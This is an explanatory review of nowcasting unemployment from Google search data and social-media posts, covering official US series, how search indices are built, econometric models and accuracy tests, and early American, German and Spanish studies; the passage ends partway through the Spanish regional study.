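# Nowcasting unemployment from search queries and social media: methods, reported accuracy and limits

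## Unemployment figures, search indices and tweets: what the data are

Governments publish unemployment figures after the period they describe. The delay is days or weeks in the United States, depending on the series, and has run to months elsewhere. A nowcast estimates such a statistic before the official figure appears, for a month or week that is still running or has just ended. Since 2005 researchers have tried to nowcast unemployment from how often people search online for terms such as "jobs" and from what they write on Twitter (now X). Central banks took an interest early. *The predictive power of Google searches in forecasting unemployment* (D'Amuri and Marcucci, 2012) already cites reports on the usefulness of Google data for Spain, the United Kingdom and Australia.

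Most American studies try to predict one of two official series, the monthly unemployment rate or the weekly count of new benefit claims. The two series differ in what they measure, how precisely they measure it, and how soon they are published.

### The monthly unemployment rate

The US unemployment rate is the share of the labour force that is unemployed. It comes from the Current Population Survey, a household survey that the Census Bureau conducts for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). According to the BLS's *Employment Situation Technical Note*, the survey covers about 60,000 households, with questions about one week, generally the calendar week containing the 12th of the month. People aged 16 or over count as unemployed if they had no employment that week, were available for work, and had made specific active efforts to find a job at some point in the four weeks ending with that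 week. People on layoff who expect their employer to recall them need not have looked. The definition does not depend on whether someone receives unemployment benefits.

The survey estimate for November 2026 was 6.9 million unemployed people in a labour force of 170.5 million, a rate of 4.0 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The bureau published that figure on 4 December, almost three weeks after the week it describes ended on 14 November. The December figure is due on 8 January 2027, by which time the week described by the November figure will be nearly eight weeks in the past. A nowcast of the American rate can fill this gap. There is no figure for October 2025 because the federal government shut down and the bureau never collected the data.

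The rate also has sampling error, because it is estimated from a survey of 60,000 households. When the rate is around 6 per cent, the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives a 90 per cent confidence interval for the monthly change of about plus or minus 425,000 people, or 0.3 percentage point. According to the Bureau's *Calculating standard errors and confidence intervals*, the survey's design requirement is that a monthly change of roughly 0.2 point should be statistically significant at the same 6 per cent rate. The two figures differ by little more than rounding, since 425,000 people are 0.25 per cent of the present labour force.

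Most monthly changes in the US unemployment rate are too small to be statistically significant. Between August and September 2025, the published rate rose from 4.3 to 4.4 per cent. The unrounded change was 0.12 point, below the 0.21 needed for significance, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Why a +0.1 percentage point over-the-month difference in the unemployment rate*. From January 2024 to March 2026, only the changes in February and July 2024 were significant. The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding Statistical Significance in Monthly Unemployment Data* concludes that a genuine trend takes several months to show.

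In most months, the unemployment rate that nowcasters try to estimate changes by less than its margin of error. Part of each monthly change comes from which households were sampled, and search data cannot predict that part. A model that misses the published figure by 0.1 point may be closer to the true rate than the survey is, but there is no way to tell.

### Weekly initial claims

An initial claim is an application for unemployment insurance that a person files after separating from an employer. State offices count these applications in weeks ending on Saturday, and the Labor Department normally publishes a provisional national total the following Thursday. According to the department's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2025), states first report claims under the state liable to pay, then report them again a week later under the claimant's state of residence, and the department revises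 the total accordingly.

US unemployment claims fell to 181,000 in the week ending 28 November 2026, the lowest since May 1969, according to ABC News' *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969* (2026). The figure came out on 3 December, the day before the monthly unemployment rate. The four-week average was 194,000. A chart in Brown's *Jobless claims fall to multidecade low* (2026) shows that this average had mostly been between 200,000 and 240,000 since the start of 2022. The weekly figure needs some caution because the week included Thanksgiving, and holidays disrupt the seasonal adjustment.

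Seasonal adjustment can greatly change the reported movement in claims. In an ordinary week in July 2025, the raw count fell by 45,319, or 17 per cent. The Department of Labor had expected a fall of 41,275 from seasonal factors, so the adjusted series, which is the one used in headlines, fell by only 4,000. Anyone predicting "claims" has to specify the series, because a model can predict most of the raw count from the calendar alone, while predictions of the adjusted count are much harder to improve.

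Claims measure a flow, the number of people who apply in a given week, while the unemployment rate measures a stock, the share of the labour force out of work at one time. Claims can therefore be low while many people are out of work. In November 2026 few people were losing jobs, yet 1.9 million of the unemployed had been out of work for 27 weeks or more, and any initial claims they filed on losing their jobs were at least half a year old. Many unemployed people also never appear in the benefit records. In mid-July 2025 about 2 million people were claiming continuing benefits; that November the household survey counted 7.8 million unemployed. The figures are for different months, but that cannot explain so large a difference.

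Release timetables also matter for judging nowcasts. An estimate of initial claims made as the week closes is available five days before the official number. An estimate of the monthly unemployment rate can be available several weeks before the official rate, but most of the month's claims figures are already out by then, so search or tweet data have to add information to a well-established indicator that is free and nearly as quick.

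Some other countries publish unemployment figures later, which leaves more room for nowcasting. As of October 2019, Turkey's statistical office published its unemployment rate with a delay of almost three months, and each figure was a three-month average. When Bolívar, Ortiz and Rodrigo were working on *Nowcasting Turkish Unemployment Using Real Time Data From Google* (2019) that October, the latest official figure was for June. They wanted estimates for August, September and October, and Google searches up to the current day were among the few labour-market data available.

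### How a search-volume index is formed

Google Trends, the usual source of search data, does not publish the number of searches. It publishes an index of relative frequency. D'Amuri and Marcucci set out the construction. For a given week and area, let V be the number of searches that contain the term and T the number of all Google searches. The underlying quantity is the share V/T, and Google rescales the series so that its highest week equals 100:

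index for a week = 100 × (V/T in that week) ÷ (highest V/T in the period)

A change in either V or T can lower the index, and nobody outside Google can tell which one changed because only Google sees them separately. The invented figures below illustrate this.

| Week | Searches for the term | All searches | Share | Index, weeks 1–2 | Index, weeks 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 100 million | 0.050% | 100 | 67 |
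| 2 | 60,000 | 130 million | 0.046% | 92 | 62 |
| 3 | 90,000 | 120 million | 0.075% | – | 100 |

In week 2, searches for the term rise by 20 per cent, but all searches rise by 30 per cent. The term's share therefore falls, and the index drops from 100 to 92 even though more people are looking for the term. D'Amuri and Marcucci found a similar effect at the end of each year, when job-search indices dip because Christmas-related searches swell the total. In the raw data, this dip would look like a yearly improvement in the labour market. They removed it by seasonal adjustment before using the data.

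The last column also shows that when week 3 sets a new peak, the values for the first two weeks change, although nothing about those weeks has changed. The ratio between those two values stays the same, but a researcher who saved "100" for week 1 cannot simply combine it with a value for week 3 downloaded later. The Trends website rescales the data in this way at every request. In July 2025 Google (2025) announced a programming interface whose scale stays the same across requests, with data for the past five years up to two days ago. It does not give absolute numbers, and in August 2026 Google was still restricting it to a limited group of testers.

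Google computes the index from a filtered sample of searches, and the sample changes between downloads. Google says that terms with few searches appear as 0, and that it excludes repeated searches by the same person within a short time and internal searches by its own products, such as AI Mode. It also adds small random fluctuations to protect privacy, and these are most noticeable for rarely searched terms.

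All this pushes researchers towards common words. D'Amuri and Marcucci chose "jobs" because it was the most popular of the job-search terms they compared. Its search volume was about a tenth of the peak volume for "facebook", while the more specific "collect unemployment" barely registered. But "jobs" also matches every longer query that contains the word, so they had to subtract searches for "Steve Jobs". The index also doesn't separate the unemployed from employed people looking for another job.

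### Two ways of selecting tweets

Researchers using Twitter data see individual messages and have to decide which ones to count. One method is to select tweets by phrase. In the best-known case, described in *Computational Socioeconomics*, Antenucci and colleagues collected tweets containing personal expressions such as "lost my job" and combined the counts into a single index of job loss. *Blending search queries with social media data to improve forecasts* (2021) used the frequencies of more general terms, "unemployed", "unemployment" and "unemployment rate", which people use as readily when commenting on the news as when describing a lost job.

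Searching tweets for a fixed list of words takes little work and is easy to repeat, but it misses many disclosures of job loss that use none of those words, such as "they let me go this morning". In *Multilingual Detection of Personal Employment Status on Twitter*, Tonneau, Adjodah and colleagues (2022) note that such disclosures are rare among all tweets and that people word them in many different ways. The team trained language models to recognise the disclosures.

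The other method selects tweets by location, regardless of topic. In *Social media fingerprints of unemployment*, Llorente, García-Herranz and colleagues (2014) describe a data set of 19.6 million tweets with locations in Spain from November 2012 to June 2013 (145 million according to the paper's abstract). They measured when people in each area posted, which other towns they posted from and how often they misspelled words. They aimed to match differences in this behaviour between areas with differences in unemployment, so the study compares places and does not yet nowcast unemployment over time.

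Kruspe, Rode-Hasinger and colleagues (2021) distinguish three kinds of tweet location in *Changes in Twitter geolocations*. A geotagged tweet carries coordinates, originally taken from the phone's positioning system when the user allowed it. A place tag is coarser, because the user picks a nearby city, neighbourhood or venue from a list. The profile location is a line of free text that about 30 to 40 per cent of users fill in, sometimes with a joke or an invented place. It describes the account rather than the message, so someone whose profile gives Chicago may be tweeting from Madrid.

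Profile location is not obviously the worse choice for studying unemployment, since official statistics place people where they live. Llorente and colleagues also wanted to know where users lived, but inferred it from where they tweeted. They kept users with more than five geolocated tweets, at least 40 per cent of them from one municipality, and treated that municipality as home. This reduced the number of users from 570,000 to 320,000.

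Tweets with coordinates have become much harder to get. Twitter announced in June 2019 that it would remove the option to attach a precise location. Kruspe and colleagues found that even before that, most tweets with coordinates came from Instagram, where users can choose any location in the world, so the coordinates may not show where the person was. Their figures start in May 2019, so we can't tell from them how common this was when the Spanish data were collected.

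Estimates of the share of tweets that carried coordinates differ by a factor of ten or more. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Geotagging Behavior on Twitter*, Huang and Carley (2019) examined 40 billion tweets and found that 2.31 per cent had a place tag or coordinates, and 0.55 per cent had coordinates. Kruspe and colleagues put the share with coordinates at 0.01 to 0.05 per cent. The difference may arise partly because the first study gathered the past tweets of 20 million users, while the second sampled Twitter's public stream. On either estimate, very few tweets both mention a lost job and carry coordinates. This helps explain why researchers have mostly used phrase counts for national estimates, while the Spanish study of small areas used everything people posted.

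### Why searches and posts might come first

The case for using search queries and tweets is that they may show job losses before official figures do. Marketplace's *What to make of recent unemployment data* (2026) describes initial claims as "where layoffs show up first", which is right among official figures, but a person who loses a job may look up how to claim benefits, search for vacancies or tell friends online before filing a claim.

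Suppose an employer lays off a worker on Monday 23 November 2026. If she searches for "unemployment benefits" that evening, the search can enter Google's data within about two days. If she files a claim by Saturday, the total published on 3 December includes it. She still had a job during the November survey week, so she can first count as unemployed in the December survey week, 6 to 12 December. The December rate appears on 8 January, more than six weeks after she lost her job.

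Some people may look up unemployment benefits before they lose their jobs. Bolívar and colleagues inferred this after finding that searches for "unemployment benefit" and "unemployment insurance" helped to explain Turkish unemployment three months later. Both terms carried less weight in the model than past unemployment, the two measures of economic activity and current searches for "finding a job". The evidence for the inference is weak because, taken alone, searches for "unemployment insurance" had almost no correlation with the unemployment rate three months later (−0.02). *Blending search queries with social media data to improve forecasts* suggests that people look for work privately on Google and express the fear of losing it publicly on Twitter, so searches would be better for estimating current unemployment and tweets for forecasting the months ahead. The paper offers this as a possible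 explanation for its forecasting results and does not test it on individual users' behaviour.

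## How a nowcast is built and how its accuracy is measured

On the last day of a month, an American forecaster knows the unemployment rate up to the month before and has search data for nearly all of the current month. A nowcasting model is a formula that turns these data into an estimate of the current rate. Researchers fit the formula to past months, for which they know the official rate, and then apply it to the current month.

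In the models below, yₜ is the unemployment rate in month t, and yₜ₋₁ is the rate one month earlier. The search-volume index or tweet count for month t is xₜ. The error eₜ is the part of yₜ that the model does not explain. The remaining letters are coefficients, numbers that the researcher estimates from past data, usually by minimizing the sum of the squared errors.

### The autoregressive model and the added index

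An autoregressive (AR) model predicts the rate from its own past. With one lag it is:

yₜ = a + b yₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Its main use here is as a benchmark. Unemployment changes slowly, so b is usually close to 1 and the model predicts a rate close to last month's. Tuhkuri (2016), in *Forecasting Unemployment with Google Searches*, fitted a version of this model to the US rate from January 2004 to October 2014, using logarithms and adding the rate of a year earlier to allow for the season:

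log yₜ = a + b log yₜ₋₁ + c log yₜ₋₁₂ + eₜ

The estimate of b was 0.983, and the model had an R-squared of 0.962 without any search data at all. Tuhkuri then added one term for searches:

log yₜ = a + b log yₜ₋₁ + c log yₜ₋₁₂ + d xₜ + eₜ

Here xₜ is an index of searches for 13 phrases, such as "unemployment benefits" and "unemployment office". The estimate of d was 0.0044, so a one-point rise in the index was associated with an unemployment rate about 0.44 per cent higher, for example 6.03 instead of 6.00. Adding the index raised R-squared to 0.969. Most studies likewise compare two models that differ only in whether they include the search index, which isolates what searches add.

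The search dates have to match the survey dates. D'Amuri and Marcucci built each month's index from the survey week and the three weeks before it. An index for the whole calendar month would include searches made after the survey week.

The benchmark also has to use only the figures available at the time of the nowcast. A fair benchmark made in October 2019 for Turkey's August unemployment rate would have had to start from the June rate, the latest one published.

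### Distributed lags and vector autoregressions

A distributed-lag model allows for searches or posts that run ahead of the official figures by including several past values of the index:

yₜ = a + b yₜ₋₁ + d₀ xₜ + d₁ xₜ₋₁ + d₂ xₜ₋₂ + eₜ

If d₂ is large and d₀ is near zero, a rise in searches precedes a change in unemployment by about two months. Researchers have used the same form to predict weekly benefit claims from tweets.

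Each extra lag adds a coefficient for every search term, so the number grows quickly when there are many terms. *High-Dimensional Forecasting in the Presence of Unit Roots and Cointegration* (Smeekes and Wijler, 2019) nowcasts Dutch unemployment from 87 Google series. With current values and three lags of everything, such a model has 351 coefficients, but each estimate used only 100 months of data, so ordinary regression has no unique solution. Smeekes and Wijler instead used penalised regression, which adds a penalty for every nonzero coefficient and so removes many of the terms.

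Forecasting unemployment in later months is harder because the search data for those months don't exist yet either. Tuhkuri used a separate model for each horizon, with search index values that were already available. D'Amuri and Marcucci forecast the index itself with a simple autoregressive (AR) model and put the result into the unemployment equation.

A vector autoregression (VAR) predicts the two series together:

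yₜ = a₁ + b₁ yₜ₋₁ + d₁ xₜ₋₁ + e₁ₜ

xₜ = a₂ + b₂ yₜ₋₁ + d₂ xₜ₋₁ + e₂ₜ

A VAR can forecast several months ahead because each month's predictions can serve as inputs for the next. Researchers also use it for the Granger test, which checks whether past values of one series help to predict a second series when the model already includes the second series' own past values. For searches and unemployment, the test checks whether the data are compatible with d₁ = 0, and the reverse test checks whether they are compatible with b₂ = 0.

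In Tuhkuri's data, past searches helped to predict unemployment (a chi-squared statistic of 22.83, p < 0.001), but past unemployment did not help to predict searches (0.04, p = 0.84). This pattern is expected if searches contain new information about unemployment. It doesn't show that searching causes unemployment, although the usual term for the result is that searches "Granger-cause" unemployment. Layoffs may cause both, with searches responding first. The test also uses the complete data set at once, so it doesn't directly measure how well a forecaster would have done at the time.

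### Seasonal patterns and shared trends

Unemployment and searches both follow seasonal patterns. If both peak every January, a search index can seem to predict unemployment when it only reflects the time of year. Seasonal adjustment estimates how far each month usually deviates from the yearly average and removes that deviation. If the unemployment rate is normally 0.3 percentage points above its yearly average in January, a raw January figure of 4.6 per cent becomes 4.3 per cent.

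D'Amuri and Marcucci paired their seasonally adjusted Google index with the official seasonally adjusted unemployment rate, whereas Tuhkuri kept the raw rate and relied on the term for the year before to capture seasonal patterns. Adjusting the whole series once before testing a model on past data gives the model a little information from the future, because the usual adjustment programs estimate the January pattern from later Januaries as well as earlier ones.

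Trends cause a more serious problem. Some series have a unit root, which means they have no fixed level to return to and each shock permanently shifts their path. Two unrelated series of this kind can easily drift in the same direction for years. Regressing one on the other will then often give a high R-squared and an apparently significant coefficient, which is called spurious regression. The American unemployment rate rose steeply from 2008 to late 2009, and any search term that happened to become popular in those years would correlate with it.

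To check for spurious correlation, D'Amuri and Marcucci replaced "jobs" in their models with the search term unrelated to job search that correlated best with unemployment in their estimation period. None of the resulting models ranked among the best at forecasting. Tuhkuri did a similar check with "facebook", which did not improve the predictions. These results make it less likely that search terms about work and benefits succeeded only because they shared a trend with unemployment.

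The simplest protection is to keep yₜ₋₁ in the model, as all the equations above do, so that the index helps only if it explains something last month's rate does not. Another is to model monthly changes, such as Δyₜ = yₜ − yₜ₋₁, instead of levels. Changes in two unrelated drifting series are seldom correlated, but a model of changes alone ignores any real long-run link between searches and the level of unemployment.

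An error-correction model keeps both:

Δyₜ = a + c Δxₜ − g (yₜ₋₁ − m − h xₜ₋₁) + eₜ

The expression m + h xₜ₋₁ is the unemployment rate that normally accompanies last month's level of searches. The bracket is the gap between the actual and normal rates, and g is the share of that gap that closes in a month. With invented values of m = 2, h = 0.1 and g = 0.2, a search index of 50 goes with a normal rate of 7 per cent. If the actual rate was 6.5 per cent, the model adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 point to its prediction for the coming month. The model makes sense only if the two series are cointegrated, meaning that the gap doesn't drift even if each series does. Askitas and Zimmermann used an error-correction model for Germany in *Google Econometrics and Unemployment Forecasting* (2009), one of the first studies with Google data.

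It is often hard to tell from the data which treatment is right. D'Amuri and Marcucci could not reject a unit root in the US unemployment rate for 1967 to 2011, but did reject one for 2004 to 2011. They and Tuhkuri modelled the level of unemployment anyway, reasoning that a percentage between 0 and 100 cannot drift without limit. Smeekes and Wijler ran several tests on Dutch unemployment and got conflicting results on whether it had zero, one or two unit roots. They advise against modelling levels when there are dozens of search series, because automatic selection methods cannot reliably distinguish cointegrated series from spurious ones.

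In their Dutch nowcasts, models with an error-correction term were always at least as accurate as the matching models without one, but any improvement was marginal.

### Weekly searches in a monthly model

All these models take one value of the index per month, but Google publishes search data by the week or day. Researchers usually average the weekly or daily values, which can discard useful information. For example, a month with weekly values of 80, 40, 40 and 40 has the same average, 50, as a month with 40, 40, 40 and 80. In the United States, though, the first surge comes before the week the unemployment survey covers and the second comes after it, so only the first can be related to that month's rate.

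A mixed-data sampling (MIDAS) regression gives each week its own weight:

yₜ = a + b yₜ₋₁ + d (w₁ x₁ₜ + w₂ x₂ₜ + w₃ x₃ₜ + w₄ x₄ₜ) + eₜ

Here x₁ₜ is the index in the first week of month t, and the weights w₁ to w₄ add up to 1. If every weight is a quarter, the model uses the monthly average. A researcher can estimate four weekly weights freely, but thirty daily values would need too many coefficients, so the weights usually follow a smooth curve described by one or two numbers. Ghysels and colleagues developed the method in papers from 2004 onwards, according to *Comparative analysis of Mixed-Data Sampling (MIDAS) model compared to Lag-Llama model* (2024).

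Because most months do not contain a whole number of weeks, one way to prepare the data is to divide every month into days 1–7, 8–14, 15–21 and 22 to the end.

MIDAS also lets a forecaster revise the nowcast as each week's searches arrive. Smith (2016), in *Google's MIDAS Touch*, did this for British unemployment over an eight-week period. Smith believed this was the first economic application of MIDAS to Google data. Maas, in *Short-term forecasting of the US unemployment rate*, combined weekly searches for "unemployment" with weekly initial claims. Boss, Longo and Onorante (2025), in *Nowcasting the euro area with social media data*, used daily data from Reddit. They used a language model to label posts and comments in a forum about Europe as pointing to higher unemployment, lower unemployment or neither, then turned the labels into a daily index.

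### Fit and tests on past data

The easiest way to judge a model is by its in-sample fit, or how closely it matches the data used to estimate it. This makes the model look more accurate than it is, because adding a term to an ordinary regression can never lower its R-squared, even when the term is random noise.

A pseudo-out-of-sample test comes closer to a forecaster's position. Tuhkuri's worked as follows:

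1. Estimate both models, with and without the index, on the 48 months up to December 2007.
2. Predict January 2008 with each model and record the errors.
3. Move the 48-month window forward by one month, estimate both models again and predict February 2008.
4. Continue to October 2014, which gives 82 pairs of errors.

This is a rolling window, whereas an expanding window always starts in the same month and grows. A rolling window drops old data, which helps if people change how they search, but it leaves fewer months for estimating the coefficients. Tuhkuri also tried windows of 24 and 60 months and found that the size of the gain from searches varied somewhat.

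An index can be statistically significant in the full sample without clearly improving out-of-sample accuracy. Tuhkuri's index was significant at the 1 per cent level in the full sample, but in the pseudo-out-of-sample test it reduced the average error by only about 4 per cent relative to the benchmark, and this difference was not statistically significant.

The test is "pseudo" because the researcher already knows what happened. Official figures may have been revised since, and a researcher who doesn't use the figures available at the time gives the model better data than a forecaster would have had. Knowledge of later events can also influence the choice of search terms. Tuhkuri picked the 13 phrases with the highest search volumes in Google advertising data from 2014, which a forecaster in 2008 could not have used. This probably did little harm, because Tuhkuri chose the phrases for their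 popularity and not for how well they predicted unemployment.

Trying many versions and reporting the one with the smallest out-of-sample errors is risky, because some versions will do well by luck. D'Amuri and Marcucci compared more than 500 models, and Boss and colleagues compared 120 versions of their Reddit index for unemployment alone. A version selected this way will probably do less well in later years than its reported errors suggest. A clean test would choose the version using data from one period and measure its errors in another.

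### Error measures and what a percentage gain means

For each month in the test, the forecast error is the prediction minus the official rate. There are four common ways to average these errors:

- Mean absolute error (MAE) ignores the signs and takes the average.
- Mean squared error (MSE) squares each error first, so large misses count for much more.
- Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the MSE, which brings it back to percentage points.
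- Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) expresses each error as a percentage of the actual rate before averaging.

The same forecasts can show very different gains on these measures. Suppose that a benchmark misses by 0.1 percentage point in each of three months and by 0.5 in a fourth, and that a model with search data misses by the same amounts except in the fourth month, when it misses by 0.3. The MAE falls by 25 per cent, the RMSE by 35 per cent and the MSE by 57 per cent.

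If the RMSE falls by a proportion r, the MSE falls by exactly 1 − (1 − r)². For small gains, the percentage reduction in MSE is nearly twice that in RMSE. No such formula connects either measure with the MAE, because the relation depends on how the errors vary from month to month.

A longer invented example shows how these measures relate to R-squared. Suppose that over some period the unemployment rate has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and an AR model predicts it with an RMSE of 0.16. Adding a search index cuts the RMSE by 10 per cent, to 0.144. The MSE then falls from 0.0256 to 0.0207, or by 19 per cent. To find R-squared, divide the MSE by the variance of the rate, which is 1.5² = 2.25, and subtract the result from 1:

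AR model: 1 − 0.0256 ÷ 2.25 = 0.989

AR model with searches: 1 − 0.0207 ÷ 2.25 = 0.991

One could therefore report the same improvement as 19 per cent, as 10 per cent, or as a rise of 0.002 in R-squared. The improvement is 0.016 percentage points, about a sixth of the smallest step in the published rate. Unemployment is so persistent that last month's rate alone produces a high R-squared. A study that reports an R-squared of 0.9 for searches, without comparing them with an AR model, has therefore not shown that searches improve the forecast.

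The formula also shows that R-squared is a percentage gain in MSE over a benchmark that uses the whole period's average rate as the forecast for every month. This is about the weakest benchmark possible. The next table, whose figures are all invented, keeps the search model's RMSE at 0.144 and changes only the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Benchmark's RMSE | Cut in RMSE | Cut in MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
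| Average rate every month | 1.50 | 90% | 99% |
| AR model that ignores the season | 0.20 | 28% | 48% |
| Well-specified AR model | 0.16 | 10% | 19% |
| AR model with initial claims | 0.15 | 4% | 8% |

The nowcasts are equally accurate in every row, so a reported gain can't be interpreted without knowing the benchmark.

Tuhkuri's study shows how hard it can be to find a good benchmark. The benchmark's average error was 4.58 per cent of the actual rate, and adding search data reduced it to 4.38 per cent. At an unemployment rate of 8 per cent, the error would fall from about 0.37 to 0.35 percentage points. The data were not seasonally adjusted, and the benchmark's estimated coefficient on the rate a year earlier was −0.01, so it hardly allowed for seasonal patterns. Part of the gain may therefore have come from seasonal information in the search index. The best number of lags by the standard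 criteria was 13, but Tuhkuri judged that too many coefficients to estimate from 130 months of data. The gain from searches was slightly smaller against benchmarks with two or three lags.

The measured gain also depends on the period used to estimate the rival model. According to the introduction to D'Amuri and Marcucci's paper, the MSE of their best search model was 28 per cent below that of the best rival estimated on the same few years, but only 18 per cent below that of the best rival estimated on data going back to 1967. In RMSE, the reductions are about 15 and 9 per cent. The figures in the paper's results section imply smaller reductions. The comparison with the long-sample rival is more useful, because a forecaster without search data would have no reason to ignore four decades of unemployment figures.

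### Testing whether a gain is more than luck

Even a useless index will beat its benchmark in some periods. The Diebold–Mariano test asks whether the difference in accuracy is larger than chance would explain. For each month, take the benchmark's squared error minus the search model's squared error, and call the result dₜ. Then compute:

DM = √P × (average of dₜ) ÷ s

P is the number of months in the test, and s measures how much dₜ varies, allowing for any correlation between neighbouring months. If the two models are equally accurate, DM should roughly follow a standard normal distribution, so a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

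In the invented example, the average of dₜ is 0.0256 − 0.0207 = 0.0049. If s is 0.02, five years of monthly nowcasts give a DM of about 1.9, which is just short of significance. A real improvement of 10 per cent in RMSE can go undetected for years. A recession makes detection even harder, because a few very large errors raise s. Tuhkuri attributed the insignificant result over the full period to the short sample and the small gain.

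Another objection to using the Diebold–Mariano test here is that the benchmark is nested in the search model, so setting the coefficient on the search index to zero turns the search model into the benchmark. According to Estima's *DMARIANO*, the documentation for a procedure in a statistics program, researchers should not apply the test to nested models and should use one by Clark and McCracken instead. If the index is useless, the two models are the same, and their errors differ only because the search model estimates an unnecessary coefficient. The normal distribution then approximates the test statistic's distribution poorly. Estimating the extra coefficient also adds noise to the search model's forecasts, so the standard test tends to miss indices that do help.

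D'Amuri and Marcucci still used the test because only some of their models were nested, but they noted that it has little power to detect differences. An insignificant result is therefore only weak evidence that search data don't help.

Researchers can compare many models using a model confidence set. They first test whether all the models are equally accurate. If the test rejects equal accuracy, they drop the worst model and repeat the test on the rest until it no longer rejects. Smeekes and Wijler applied this procedure to 64 months of Dutch nowcasts at a 90 per cent confidence level. All but one of their methods using Google data had a lower MSE than the AR benchmark, but the differences were not significant under this procedure.

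## Studies of fit: how closely searches and geotagged tweets match unemployment

The earliest studies of searches and unemployment mainly report correlations, or regressions fitted to all the available months. American and German researchers each followed one country over time. A Spanish team later used geotagged tweets to compare regions.

### American job searches, 2001–2003

*Using Web-based Search Data to Predict Macroeconomic Statistics* (Ettredge, Gerdes and Karuga, 2005) was apparently the first published attempt to explain US unemployment with search counts. It appeared before Google released any search data, and its counts came from WordTracker, a service that issued weekly lists of popular search terms for marketers. WordTracker collected its data from metasearch engines, which pass each query on to several search engines. It avoided the main engines because software that checks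 website rankings inflated their search counts.

The team picked six terms that job seekers would probably use: "job search", "jobs", "monster.com", "resume", "employment" and "job listings". They divided the searches for these terms by all searches, then regressed the seasonally adjusted number of unemployed people on this share. The data ran for 77 weeks, from September 2001 to March 2003, which gave only 17 months for the regression. The team interpolated ten missing weekly reports.

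Searches over a 60-day period gave an adjusted R-squared of 0.365 when the period ended one week before the end of the month, 0.360 when it ended two weeks before, 0.231 at three weeks and 0.248 at four. The official number appears early in the following month, so the searches matched it moderately well two to three weeks before its release. An index built only from each Friday's searches fitted much worse and was not significant. The team suspected that Fridays did not represent the whole week.

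The estimate of fit is very uncertain because it is based on only 17 months. The adjusted R-squared of 0.365 corresponds to a correlation of 0.64. Even if the months were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the unadjusted R-squared would run from about 0.05 to 0.73, and they are not, because the 60-day periods of neighbouring months share about half their searches. There was also little variation to explain, since the number of unemployed people stayed between 8.0 and 8.7 million.

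Ettredge and colleagues compared searches with initial claims over the same months. Claims gave adjusted R-squareds of 0.12 to 0.15, and their coefficient had the wrong sign, with more claims associated with fewer unemployed people. One possible reason is that claims can fall after a wave of layoffs while the number of people out of work is still rising. Over a longer period of 41 months, claims had the expected sign and an adjusted R-squared of 0.939. Searches therefore matched unemployment better than claims did in a period when claims matched it unusually poorly. The contrast also shows how much a fit can depend on the months studied.

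The team also ran the regression separately by age and sex. Searches were significantly related to unemployment among men aged 20 and over, but not among women or teenagers. The team suggested that women might rely more on networks of friends to find work. With so few months of data, the difference could also be due to chance.

### German searches, 2004–2009

Askitas and Zimmermann recall in *The Internet as a Data Source for Advancement in Social Sciences* (2015) that they did not know of the American study when they wrote their 2009 paper on Germany. They used the monthly unemployment rate, without seasonal adjustment, for the 64 months from January 2004 to April 2009.

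*Big Data and Unemployment Analysis* (Simionescu and Zimmermann, 2017) describes four groups of search terms, covering the unemployment rate, the unemployment office or agency, personnel consultants and the most popular search sites. Each group contained one to eight terms joined by "or", so a search for any of them counted. Zimmermann explained in an interview with Wittenberg (2009) that a single term often fails to capture an activity such as looking for information from the employment agency.

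Accounts differ on how early the method gives an estimate. Zimmermann said the aim was to know the direction of unemployment a month early, while Jelveh, in *Google As Unemployment Predictor*, reports good predictions two weeks before the official release. The interview appeared on 17 June 2009 and already gave a prediction for June, which can only have used searches from the first half of that month or earlier.

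The German error-correction model used changes over a year instead of a month. Simionescu and Zimmermann give the equation for a follow-up study that Askitas and Zimmermann published in July 2009. For a single group of search terms it is:

yₜ − yₜ₋₁₂ = a + b yₜ₋₁₂ + c (xₜ − xₜ₋₁₂) + d xₜ₋₁₂ + eₜ

Each further group adds its own c and d terms. To estimate the rate for May 2009, the model starts from the rate for May 2008 and adds a correction. The correction depends on how high unemployment and searches were in May 2008 and on how much searches changed over the following year. Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier removes most of the seasonal pattern, but the first twelve months of data serve only as a starting point.

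The follow-up used data from 53 months, January 2005 to May 2009, and three revised groups of search terms, covering the labour office, job search and short-time work, in which a firm cuts its employees' hours and the state replaces part of their lost pay. The model with all three groups had an adjusted R-squared of 0.943. The same kind of model had 0.887 when it used the DAX, the German stock-market index, instead of searches, and 0.863 when it used an employment indicator that the Ifo institute in Munich compiles from company data.

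These are high figures for changes in unemployment, which are usually harder to explain than levels. But a change over twelve months is the sum of twelve monthly changes, and a forecaster estimating the May rate already knows eleven of them. The equation leaves out last month's rate, so the fit attributed to searches includes movements that the official figures had already shown. The model also has eight coefficients, and the 53 months of data include only one large turn in the labour market. Zimmermann told Wittenberg that German unemployment had fallen regularly until late 2008 and began to rise again that December. Jelveh doubted at the time that the method would stay reliable when the economy was changing fast.

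In the German data, searches for the labour office and for short-time work rose with unemployment, but more job searches went with lower unemployment. This may be because people with jobs look for new ones when employers are hiring, though the coefficient for job searches also depends on which other searches are in the model. In the American data, a higher share of job searches went with higher unemployment, so forecasters have to estimate the relationship separately for each country.

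Later studies in other countries had mixed results. Simionescu and Zimmermann report that one team found searches helped to explain unemployment in Italy, France and Portugal but not in Spain. Another team found that searches helped in the Czech Republic and Hungary but not in Poland or Slovakia, and a study of Ukraine found no useful relation. Simionescu and Zimmermann suggest low internet use as one reason for the Ukrainian result, though the researcher may also have chosen unsuitable search terms.

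### Tweets and unemployment in Spanish regions

Llorente and colleagues computed one set of figures for each Spanish area from seven months of tweets and compared it with that area's unemployment in June 2013.

They first had to decide what counted as an area. Spanish municipalities range from 7 inhabitants to 3.2 million, and many people live in one and work in another. The team therefore grouped municipalities by people's movements:

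1. They counted a trip whenever a user tweeted from two municipalities in succession on the same day. This gave 1.9 million trips by 220,000 users.
2. They built a network in which the link between two municipalities was stronger the more trips people made between them.
3. They ran Infomap, an algorithm that finds clusters in networks, and obtained 340 clusters with an average of 21 municipalities.
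4. They dropped clusters with fewer than five municipalities. The rest still contained 96 per cent of the population.

The resulting areas resembled the traditional Spanish counties, or *comarcas*. The paper's ordinary and adjusted R-squareds together imply that the regressions used between 110 and 145 areas.

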